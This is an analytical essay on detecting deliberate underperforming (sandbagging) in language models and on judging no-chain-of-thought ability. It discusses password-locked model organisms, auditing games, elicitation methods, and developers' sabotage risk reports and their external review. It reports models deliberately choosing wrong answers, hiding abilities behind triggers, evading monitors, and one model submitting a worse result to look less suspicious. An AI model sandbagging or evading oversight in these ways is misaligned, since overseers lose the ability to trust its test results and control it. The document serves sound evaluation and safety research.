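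An agent that plans perfectly will hold back to stay under the limit. When the limit is generous, it starts with its most dangerous action and becomes cautious later. To test for this, the researchers compare how probable the observed scores would be for this agent and for one that can only take the weakest action. In their set-up, the most dangerous action earns the top score 75% of the time and the weakest action 1% of the time. If the agent hiding its ability starts with its most dangerous action, it is therefore 75 times as likely as the less capable agent to get a top score on the first test.

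The test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points, but it was almost useless with a limit of 100, even when the agent could expect only 100 further rounds after its release. A single top score is worth 90 points, so an agent under the stricter limit has to act harmlessly almost from the start, and its scores look like those of an incapable agent.

These results come from simulations, and the evaluator had to know exactly how a hiding agent would play. The method is also hard to apply to a typical no-CoT run, where the evaluator poses each question in a fresh conversation. The model can't see how many tasks it has already solved, so it can't manage a running total. The method might suit a long agentic test better, but nobody seems to have tried it on a language model.

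### What written reasoning gives away

A model that reasons visibly may write that it is going to underperform. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, produced this behaviour by giving models a file about the consequences of the test. A simple warning that a high score would lead to abilities being removed had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. But after an attacking model repeatedly rewrote the file, adding invented evidence of irreversible harm and testimonials from supposed earlier victims, GPT-4o-mini's score on multiple-choice arithmetic fell from 97.8% to 4.0%. In its reasoning, it often calculated correctly and then decided to pick another letter.

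Chaudhary examined 2,419 answers that two models got wrong under these prompts but right under a harmless one. In 99.3% of them, a classifier found signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning, and the model answered correctly after Chaudhary replaced that reasoning with the model's own reasoning from the harmless run. The stated intentions are stronger evidence than the corrected answers, because the replacement text already contained a good solution.

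These models unexpectedly lost more accuracy on easy tasks than on hard ones. GPT-4o-mini lost 94 points on arithmetic but only 14 on MMLU, where it often said it would choose a wrong answer and then gave the right one. A model that needs written reasoning should lose most on the hardest tasks, so a larger loss on easy ones would be a useful clue that a model is withholding effort. But this pattern was observed with extreme prompts that no ordinary evaluation would contain.

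A no-CoT run removes this evidence. The evaluator sees only a wrong letter, with no calculation or stated decision before it. The restriction may also make careful sandbagging harder, since the model has to decide whether and how to underperform without writing out its reasoning. But a model that learned to underperform in training doesn't need to deliberate about it.

The evaluator can still read the reasoning from the ordinary run on the same tasks. If the model writes there that it should hide an ability, its no-CoT failures lose most of their value as evidence that it needs to reason. Reasoning that shows no such intent is less informative. Cacioli cites work from 2025 in which leading models, by writing false reasoning, underperformed without a monitor noticing in 16% to 36% of attempts. The reasoning may also show no such intent because the model hides only its no-CoT ability and isn't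 holding back in the ordinary run.

Asking the model whether it is sandbagging takes even less work, but is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of them, including one about whether its training had taught it to imitate a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six. Three other such models gave no false confessions.

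### The auditing game

The most thorough test of whether evaluators can catch a deliberately underperforming model is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them.

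Two of the five models were *password-locked*, meaning they had been trained to perform badly unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Researchers can use the trigger to confirm and measure the hidden ability. The other three were honest, but the red team had made them look odd. To win, the blue team had to give both locked models at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%.

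| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked, underperformed on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Locked, underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
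| Yew | Honest, a small model with extra layers that did nothing | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal states. It classified one of the five models correctly. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models it should have caught.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate a real 8-billion-parameter one, so it made mistakes that an honest small model would make. When asked to count musical instruments, it listed the right objects but ignored that there were five trombones. With its trigger, a string of special tokens, it counted the instruments correctly.

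Oak's trigger was even less conspicuous. Oak did well when the prompt described its tools with two-space indentation and badly with the usual four. The blue team suspected Oak in phase one, partly because a different prompt had raised its score on the hacking exercises by eight points. But prompts, even ones unrelated to the tasks, also raised the scores of honest models, so such a gain was weak evidence of withheld effort.

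The honest models drew suspicion for various reasons. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% on GPQA as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the small reference model that the blue team already trusted, but extra layers made it look bigger. The team therefore expected more of it and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

In phase two, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. For a given test, it fine-tuned a model repeatedly on one correct solution written by Anthropic's Claude. Cedar improved so much, on so many tasks, that the team correctly changed its mind about it. The team also cleared Maple, but ran out of time before it could train Yew or use any of the hacking exercises for training. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, so the team wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak. The team finished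 with two correct out of five.

After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 points. Both locked models had then recovered fully from a single demonstration each, but Oak's had to come from the task on which it underperformed. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either one.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on GPQA, and so did the trusted reference model on a group of general reasoning tasks. The demonstration had probably brought out an ability that the ordinary prompt had not. The blue team could see that a score had risen but could not reliably tell whether the model had been holding back or the test had been poor.

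We can't infer from the game how often evaluators would succeed in practice, because it had only one blue team and both locked models started from the same base model. Models that sandbag for their own reasons may resist training more, but they might also have to think about when and how to underperform, which could make them easier to catch if they write that thinking out.

### Other locks and other ways to open them

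Researchers had used password-locked models before the auditing game. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. When no demonstrations were available but someone could judge the answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. It can't work if the model never gives a good answer, because there is then nothing to reward.

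Fine-tuning doesn't always work better than prompting. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked versions of Mistral, a family of open models. Five worked examples in the prompt raised their scores to 57.8% and 51.4%, while fine-tuning all their weights raised them only to 28.2% and 17.8%, averaged over five attempts. The opposite happened with Cedar, which barely responded to prompts. The studies used different models, tasks and training settings, so neither result refutes the other. An evaluator should try both methods and keep the higher score.

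Changing a model's internal state can recover an ability without teaching the model the answers. Niyigaba and colleagues studied *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They measured which heads varied together when a model answered honestly and when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. With the incentive, connections within groups of related heads became sparser in all four models. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. With five worked examples in the prompt, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU from 20.0% to 47.1%. When the models were answering honestly, switching off the heads lowered scores by at most 1.25 points.

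Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain the mechanism behind such recoveries. Early layers encode the intention to underperform along one direction in the model's internal state, and a later layer uses it in producing the answer. Replacing that value, at a single layer in between, with the value it has when the model answers honestly restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs. The median recovery was 96%. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that edits of this kind can match fine-tuning at recovering abilities in password-locked models.

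Both methods failed on models with a stronger lock called *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the internal state over many layers whenever the password is missing. Tan and colleagues found no single layer where their edit worked. Fine-tuning still recovered a good deal from Niyigaba and colleagues' two circuit-broken models, with 58.4% for one and 29.4% for the other. An internal edit can therefore fail even when there is something to recover.

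These edits also require an honest state for comparison. A researcher who told a model to underperform knows which state is honest, but an evaluator who only suspects a model of underperforming may have no run that is certainly honest.

Probes have the same difficulty. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes to recognise the internal state of a model that was pretending to be dishonest. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks and were arguably the best tool in phase one. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the readings for Cedar.

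Another method adds random noise to a model's weights, in the hope of damaging whatever holds the score down before it damages the ability itself. After the game, the researchers divided each locked model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. The average was 1.09 on tasks where the model was underperforming and 1.04 where it wasn't. That difference is too small to judge a single model by. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that random changes to the weights can also improve OLMo3-7B Base, a model whose published training data and methods contain no training to sandbag. A gain from noise may therefore mean only that a slightly different model would do better.

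### Why a no-CoT test is a harder case

None of these experiments tested a model that did well when it could reason in writing and hid only its ability to answer without doing so. Such a model would be selective, as Oak was. Demonstrations that include written reasoning might leave its no-CoT score unchanged, just as training on other tasks left Oak's hacking score unchanged. The demonstrations therefore have to match the no-CoT run, with each question followed immediately by its answer.

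Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model may disrupt the particular style in which a reasoning model works. A demonstration that gives only the answer avoids this problem because it has no style to copy. A model can also learn very little from it, so a jump from 9 solved tasks to 50 after one such example would usually mean that the model already had the ability.

Some tasks can be learned from one example, though. Most models in the auditing game became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration because their opponent always played the same way, so the same moves won every time. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but the demonstration raised it by about 35, so more than half of the gain went beyond the ability the password had revealed. A developer who treated the whole gain as withheld effort would have badly overestimated how much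 Oak was hiding.

A no-CoT run also has no password that unlocks the model's full ability, so the evaluator doesn't know what score would count as full recovery. The 62 tasks solved with visible reasoning can't serve as the target, because the model may need the reasoning for many of them. If training raises the no-CoT score to 24 and no further, the trained copy may have reached its limit, or it may still be withholding effort on the other 38 tasks.

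An evaluator can test whether a model underperforms on purpose by using a task it can certainly do. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a harmless test and tells the model that the test is a proxy for a dangerous ability. An evaluator could do the same with easy sums in a no-CoT format. If the model normally gets 95% right but only 60% when the prompt mentions dangerous abilities, the drop can't come from a need for written reasoning, because the sums are the same. If it still gets 95%, that would be mildly reassuring, though the model might not have believed the claim.

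### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, since they can reveal ordinary faults that would spoil the later ones.

1. The evaluator reads the raw no-CoT outputs and repeats the run with a helpful-only version of the model. Very easy tasks in the same format show whether the model can use the format at all.
2. The evaluator varies the number of dependent steps and runs comparable models on the same tasks. A steady fall in all of them favours a need for reasoning, while failures on easy tasks call for an explanation.
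3. The evaluator gives the model easy tasks twice, once with a neutral description and once as a test of a dangerous ability. A clear drop suggests that the model underperforms when it thinks a high score is risky.
4. If the tasks allow it, the evaluator makes a multiple-choice version with the correct answers spread evenly over the positions, then looks for scores below chance and for favourite letters.
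5. The evaluator reads the visible reasoning from the ordinary run for any plan to underperform.
6. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on a single no-CoT demonstration of the task, and another copy on many. It trains a trusted model in the same way, to see how much an honest model gains.
7. If the evaluator can see inside the model, it tries probes and internal edits. The edits must not use the correct answers to the test questions, because they could then carry the answers into the model.

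Suppose the developer in the example does all this, and a copy trained on one bare answer solves 51 of the 100 tasks. The model can then do about half of the tasks without writing out its reasoning, and the developer can't rely on a monitor to catch it doing them. The developer can conclude this without knowing why the first score was so low. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers put more work into removing underperformance than into detecting it, because this kind of training corrects for both poor prompts and deliberate sandbagging.

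The cause of the initial score of 9 still affects how far the developer can trust the model. The jump to 51 isn't enough to identify that cause, because either a clumsy prompt or a decision by the model to hold back could have kept the score low. Clear evidence from the third or fifth check would favour holding back, but without it the developer can't tell which explanation is right.

If the single demonstration changes nothing and the other checks find nothing suspicious, a need for reasoning becomes the more likely explanation. However, a model could still imitate a weaker one convincingly and perform well on training examples while deliberately underperforming on the test. Taylor and colleagues consider this possible, and no experiment here rules it out.

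A gradual rise over thousands of examples is ambiguous in another way, because the copy may have learned something the released model can't do. For open-ended work, such as planning a research project, there may be no correct demonstration to train on and no reliable way to grade the result. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to the model can't carry out the last two checks and has to rely on the kinds of evidence that failed to expose Cedar.

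## How developers have argued from tests without reasoning

In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report's safety argument depends partly on what the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems, without anyone telling it to, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as by falsifying safety research results. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" and supported the rating with four claims.

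1. Models trained the way Anthropic currently trains them are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own.
2. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is so limited in opaque reasoning and long-term planning that it would find it very difficult to take ambitious harmful actions despite Anthropic's security and monitoring.

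*Opaque reasoning* means reasoning without extended thinking (Anthropic's name for the thinking block) or other visible output, so Claim 4 is partly about no-CoT ability. Anthropic's longer *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also covers weapons and automated research. It includes the same claim and gives sabotage the same rating.

### Why a saboteur would have to plan silently

Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 is probably too weak to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without easy detection. Each copy of the model would have to rederive the plan because copies can coordinate only through text that monitors or employees can read, so writing the plan down for other copies would risk detection. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model is incapable of planning sabotage silently.

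The theoretical support is the argument from fixed depth. Anthropic concedes that models often leave important information out of their written reasoning, and that reading this reasoning doesn't reliably catch harmful behaviour in general. It argues only that a model can't use the omitted information in long step-by-step reasoning. Opus 4.6 gains a little from filler tokens, but Anthropic argues that the extra computation they allow must be almost entirely parallel.

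This argument would fail if the model could hide a second message in its written reasoning, perhaps through its choice of words. To check, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, which would destroy such a code. The model did as well as before. Anthropic is optimistic that the result extends to other subjects, because maths should benefit from hidden reasoning more than most subjects do.

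METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputes this. METR expects hidden reasoning to be more useful to a model for deciding whether to cheat on a task than for doing algebra, because readable reasoning about cheating may alert a monitor and lead the developer to change the model's training.

### The scores

Anthropic measured how well its models do maths without chain of thought, using the competition problems from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. It reported the result as a *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt stated each problem five times. Opus 4.5 had about the same horizons.

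Opus 4.6 also scored highly without visible reasoning on AIME 2025, a maths contest whose problems mostly take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic disregarded this score because the problems had leaked into the training data. Taken at face value, the score would have suggested a horizon at least three times as long.

A three-minute horizon on competition maths doesn't show that a model can't plan complex sabotage without extended thinking. Such a plan would presumably take a person much longer than three minutes, but nobody has established how time spent on competition maths compares with time spent planning sabotage. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no broad assessment of which sabotage-related tasks its models can do without extended thinking. The horizon is also only the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time, so it will solve some longer problems.

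The other scores come from SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model has to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time with extended thinking, which a monitor could read, and 16% without it. This is the only result in the report that covers a dangerous ability both with and without extended thinking.

The low scores support the claim that Opus 4.6 is weak at covert work, but the two-point gap doesn't show that it needs written reasoning, since extended thinking hardly helped. The comparison is hard to interpret because extended thinking let the model reason more but also gave the monitor more to read. A greater chance of getting caught could have cancelled out a large benefit from reasoning. As with other agentic tasks, the run without thinking also wasn't necessarily a strict no-CoT run.

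What a success rate of 16% means for safety depends on the plan. If a plan needed five such side tasks to go unnoticed, and each succeeded independently, the chance of completing it would be

0.16⁵ ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. A plan that needed only one would work on the first attempt about one time in six. Anthropic's answer is that a model with a genuine hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught, and that a handful of clear attempts could lead the company to restrict it or remove it from important work. That is convincing for plans that need many steps or many attempts, and less so for one that needs a single success.

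Anthropic doesn't present SHADE-Arena as strong evidence. The test has no human baseline. Anthropic also tried several prompts but did not fine-tune the model for the test, so the model might have succeeded more often under other conditions. On another sabotage test, Anthropic placed no confidence in the results because it found Opus 4.6 clearly under-elicited. Anthropic later told METR that the model had scored low on that test. A less careful developer could have presented the low score as further evidence that the model was incapable.

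### How much of the conclusion depends on this

Anthropic considers eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest actions would be. It also rates how much protection comes from the model's lack of a motive and from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Route to catastrophe | Frequency | Complexity | Protection from lack of motive | Protection from monitoring |
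|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging particular safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting backdoors in code for later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out of Anthropic's systems | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
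| Running unauthorised copies inside Anthropic | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

Claim 4 matters most in the four rows with high complexity, because a model would struggle to work out those plans without visible reasoning. It offers little protection against a model that does safety research badly on purpose, because writing slightly worse code or proposing an unpromising experiment takes hardly any planning. For that risk, Anthropic relies mainly on the first three claims.

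Anthropic describes four things as "load-bearing" for most of these routes: its expectations before training, its tests for bad goals, its safeguards and its findings about the model's abilities. A substantial change in any one of them could substantially raise the risk. The limits on the model's abilities usually work indirectly, by giving Anthropic confidence that fairly simple monitoring is enough. If Opus 4.6 were good at opaque reasoning, the case against sabotage would be weaker but would not fail, since the evidence about the model's goals would remain.

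The claim is also reassuring only where a person or software monitors the model, because a need to write reasoning down is much less of an obstacle in a session that nobody checks. For more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, an automated supervisor examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the model produced in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Outside users' sessions had no monitoring aimed at sabotage.

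Anthropic also lists developments that would call the report into question for a later model. One is a new reasoning mechanism that lets a model at least as good as Opus 4.6 do dramatically more reasoning outside readable text. Another is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, with or without thinking. The list includes no limit for the no-CoT maths horizon, so that figure could double without automatically triggering a review.

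### The answer to the sandbagging worry

These low scores could be misleading if Opus 4.6 was holding back, or "sandbagging". Anthropic addresses this in a subsection of only two sentences. It argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to sandbag on the capability tests because the company trained it to do well on similar maths and programming tasks. Anthropic finds sandbagging harder to rule out on tests of sabotage, but considers it unlikely for the reasons behind Claim 1.

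The argument from training is plausible for maths with visible reasoning, because a model that held back would have earned lower rewards, so training would have discouraged the habit. It is less convincing for maths without a chain of thought. If the training mostly rewarded answers that followed extended thinking, the model had little pressure to do its best without that thinking. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the training required immediate answers.

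Relying on Claim 1 creates a different problem, which is that Claims 1 and 4 can fail together. Claim 4 is supposed to limit the damage if the model does have dangerous goals. But if the SHADE-Arena scores are trustworthy only because the model probably has no such goals, they offer the least protection if it does have them, which is when Anthropic would need it most. The reasoning isn't circular, because Claim 1 rests on evidence about earlier models, what the training rewarded, and how hard researchers find it to deliberately produce subtly misaligned models.

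Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it saw no signs of sandbagging in its safety tests. The model's scores on two weapons-related tests fell modestly during training, and Anthropic could not explain why, but it doesn't believe sandbagging was the cause. In an earlier exercise, researchers prompted ten copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to behave oddly in different ways, and an automated auditor found the odd behaviour in seven of them. One of the three it missed quietly underperformed at research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

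### METR's review

METR (2025) had already reviewed a pilot version of this kind of report, which Anthropic (2025) published about Claude Opus 4 using evidence up to August 20, 2025. METR found the report's reasoning mostly clear, with a few issues. The pilot included a condition that the Opus 4.6 report dropped, which was that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale in a way that gave the model greater opportunities for sabotage. METR wanted this condition restored because another developer might have weaker safeguards. This also affects the no-CoT argument, because a model's need to write down its reasoning helps less where fewer people read it.

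For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall risk rating and with Claim 4, but found a "significant issue" in the reasoning behind that claim. METR uses this label for problems that create meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion.

METR objected that Anthropic had not directly measured opaque reasoning with full elicitation. It wanted tests that pushed the model about as hard as training does, or tests with reasoning turned off. Anthropic had reported some scores without reasoning, but none came from a copy of the model fine-tuned to do its best without written reasoning, so the objection is strongest on elicitation. METR recommended using fine-tuning to study how well models can hide misaligned reasoning.

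METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with reasoning turned off. METR had not tested Opus 4.6 but thought it likely to succeed too. These results don't refute Claim 4, which is about complex plans, but they make it risky to treat the low scores as the limit of what the model can do.

METR's comments on Claim 1 seem to weaken the answer to the sandbagging worry. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5, which had a good record. METR, which saw confidential details of the training, thought the differences might be too large for this argument to be strongly reassuring. It classed this as a minor issue and still agreed with Claim 1.

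The other half of Claim 4 concerns long-term planning, and the evidence for it was also thin. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that three of them had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected they might have felt pressure to do so.

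METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, but kept the issue that the report did not measure opaque reasoning. METR published both reviews and recommended the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026).

METR's agreement should count as some evidence for the overall rating, but not because METR found the no-CoT evidence convincing. METR said it was more confident in the rating because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but this power led to only one change, a less revealing description of a minor issue.

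### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos

Two months after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) made a similar argument about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought this model might be able to do everything the eight routes required if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. It therefore stopped relying on limits to the model's general ability and relied instead on limits to what the model could do covertly and reliably, so the argument depended less on the ability question and mostly on the oversight question.

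Anthropic kept the claim about opaque reasoning for Mythos Preview but worded it more cautiously. It had said for Opus 4.6 that information missing from the written reasoning "cannot be used" in step-by-step thinking. It now said that the benefits of written reasoning "probably don't include the benefits of that specific information", and added that some tasks, such as subtle sandbagging, might not need much sequential reasoning.

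There was also less public evidence for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model's maths horizon was much longer with visible reasoning than without it, but gave neither figure, and the footnote at that point is redacted to protect intellectual property. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether the horizon without visible reasoning is still three minutes or has grown to ten. The Opus 4.6 report had given the horizon without visible reasoning but not the one with it.

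In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, an error gave the software that assigned rewards access to the model's chain of thought. This kind of training might teach a model to write reasoning that looks good while keeping other things out of it. Anthropic doesn't know whether it had that effect. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's report on that model had cited the absence of direct incentives on its written reasoning as a reason to trust that reasoning.

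Anthropic gave a fuller answer on sandbagging this time, arguing that a model has little reason to hold back on maths problems because the consequences of a high or low score aren't obvious. That seems reasonable for an ordinary maths test. It may become less true as developers publish reports that use no-CoT maths as safety evidence, since later models may learn about this from their training data.

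Tests of covert behaviour have much clearer consequences, and Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging on them. Scores on its tests with secret side tasks had changed plausibly from one model generation to the next, which was reassuring because that pattern would be hard to fake without visible planning. A version of Mythos Preview trained to refuse less did no better on SHADE-Arena, so refusals probably weren't holding the score down. But in one transcript from a different evaluation, the model deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, but less confident than it had been for earlier models.

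Anthropic had still not done the task-specific fine-tuning that could have settled more of this. Its reason was that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning could teach it to hide things better than the released model can. The fine-tuning would then be teaching an ability rather than eliciting one the model already had. That is a good reason not to fine-tune on those tests, but it doesn't apply to no-CoT maths, where a copy of the model can be trained on questions and answers alone.

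### The August report

By August 2026 the claim had moved from fourth place to first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a new 186-page risk report, which also disclosed an unreleased Anthropic model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator thezvi (2026), Claim 1 is now that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence includes the models' weak opaque reasoning and their difficulty in keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to act.

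Anthropic had therefore kept the claim for its later models and made more of the argument depend on it. thezvi reports that the company worried it might be wrong about these covert capabilities and accepted that many of its other claims would fail if it was. A company that sees no sign of bad goals in a model can infer that there are none only if the model couldn't have hidden the signs.

Anthropic also became less confident overall. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 to describe the alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". The August report then raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). On thezvi's reading, the specific claims still supported a "very low" rating, and Anthropic chose the higher one because its uncertainty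 had grown.

thezvi thinks that the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence. Most of it comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice every warning sign, because it had overlooked three cases in which its models hacked real websites during an evaluation until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts.

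## Which score should be compared with a danger threshold

The score to compare with a danger threshold depends on what the developer is claiming. A claim that nobody could use the model to make a biological weapon is false if somebody could do so in even one setting. If the developer claims that the model couldn't plan sabotage without writing the plan where a monitor would read it, only successful planning without readable reasoning would disprove the claim.

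In the invented example, the model solved 62 of 100 tasks with visible reasoning. Its no-CoT score rose to 24 after the developer improved the prompt and fine-tuned a copy. The developer's threshold is 50, so only the score with visible reasoning exceeds it.

### Two claims and two rules

For misuse, and for any claim about what a model can do at all, the developer should use the *best score*, which is the highest score under any reasoning setting open to a user or attacker:

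best score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

Each *s* is the score under one setting, such as no reasoning, brief reasoning or the longest reasoning the model allows. Lower scores don't change the maximum, so the 24 doesn't help the developer stay below the threshold. A no-CoT score affects the comparison only when it is the highest, as it was for Qwen-7B on programming.

The list of settings depends on the attacker. A customer can use only the settings that the product offers, but a thief who copies the model's weights can turn disabled settings back on and fine-tune the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of models able to help with chemical or biological weapons make a safety argument that covers both kinds of attacker. Under that standard, a developer can't shorten the list by switching off the thinking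 block for customers.

Even the maximum score can slightly understate what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked can turn reasoning on or off for each task. In the developer's first two runs, the model solved 62 tasks with reasoning and one more only without it, for a total of 63. One extra task could easily be luck, but twenty would be a reason to include them in the score.

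The second claim should be tested with the *best no-CoT score*, the highest the developer can get with any prompt, filler or training. When a safeguard assumes that dangerous work needs readable reasoning, this score has to stay below the threshold. An average over several prompts is too lenient. Schulz makes this point about a related test of whether a model can disguise its reasoning from a monitor. If any prompt brings out that ability, a developer who relies on monitoring in wide use has to assume the model has it, because the model will probably come across descriptions of the trick, including in research papers. The same argument seems to apply to a no-CoT ability that appears only with filler. Schulz is less strict about monitoring that only has to work during pre-release testing, when the developer controls what the model reads.

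| Best score | Best no-CoT score | What the developer can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Below | The model lacks the ability under any setting |
| Above | Below | The model has the ability but needs to write, so a monitor can be one of the safeguards |
| Above | Above | The model can do the work silently, so the safeguards can't depend on reading its reasoning |

The best score can't be below the threshold while the best no-CoT score is above it, because the best score also counts no-CoT results. In the middle row, a wide gap between the two scores is part of the safety argument, because a monitor can read the model's reasoning on the tasks it can do only with written reasoning.

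The two scores may need different thresholds. A novice who wants help with an attack may need a model that is competent at many steps, while a model acting on its own may need only one success that nobody notices. A model could also do the few incriminating steps silently and write out the rest in a harmless-looking way. A no-CoT run doesn't measure that mixture, because it forbids all written reasoning. Both points are reasons to set a lower threshold for the no-CoT score, and 50 is probably too high.

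Some safeguards don't need the second rule. For example, a classifier that blocks dangerous laboratory instructions checks the model's answer, which contains the instructions whether or not the model reasoned first.

### What the developers' own rules require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these applies to models that significantly help people with basic technical training, and the other to models that can replace scarce experts. The remaining two thresholds concern misaligned models in high-stakes settings and models that automate research. None specifies a reasoning setting or a test score, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's regular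 risk reports must include capability evaluations and their results, but the rules for those reports set no standard for eliciting a model's capabilities.

The two weapons thresholds concern what people could do with the model, so the model's best score should be compared with them. The misalignment threshold is closer to the oversight question. It covers models with a moderate capacity for "subterfuge". Anthropic recommends evidence that includes tests showing that a model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which it says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. No-CoT scores are natural evidence for this, and Anthropic used some to support its claim about opaque reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them.

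Leaving the setting unspecified has caused problems before. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of compliance with the policy and found, among other shortcomings, that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques "such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting" (Anthropic, 2026). (Best-of-N means letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer.) The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps. Still, some of the scores behind its early threshold decisions were not best scores in the sense used here.

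OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to the best-score rule. It calls for evaluations that approximate what a capable adversary could get out of the model, using the most capable system settings, good supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. For a reasoning model, these settings will normally include long reasoning, though the framework doesn't single reasoning out. OpenAI read its cyber threshold this way when it designated Astra as Critical, basing the decision on what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

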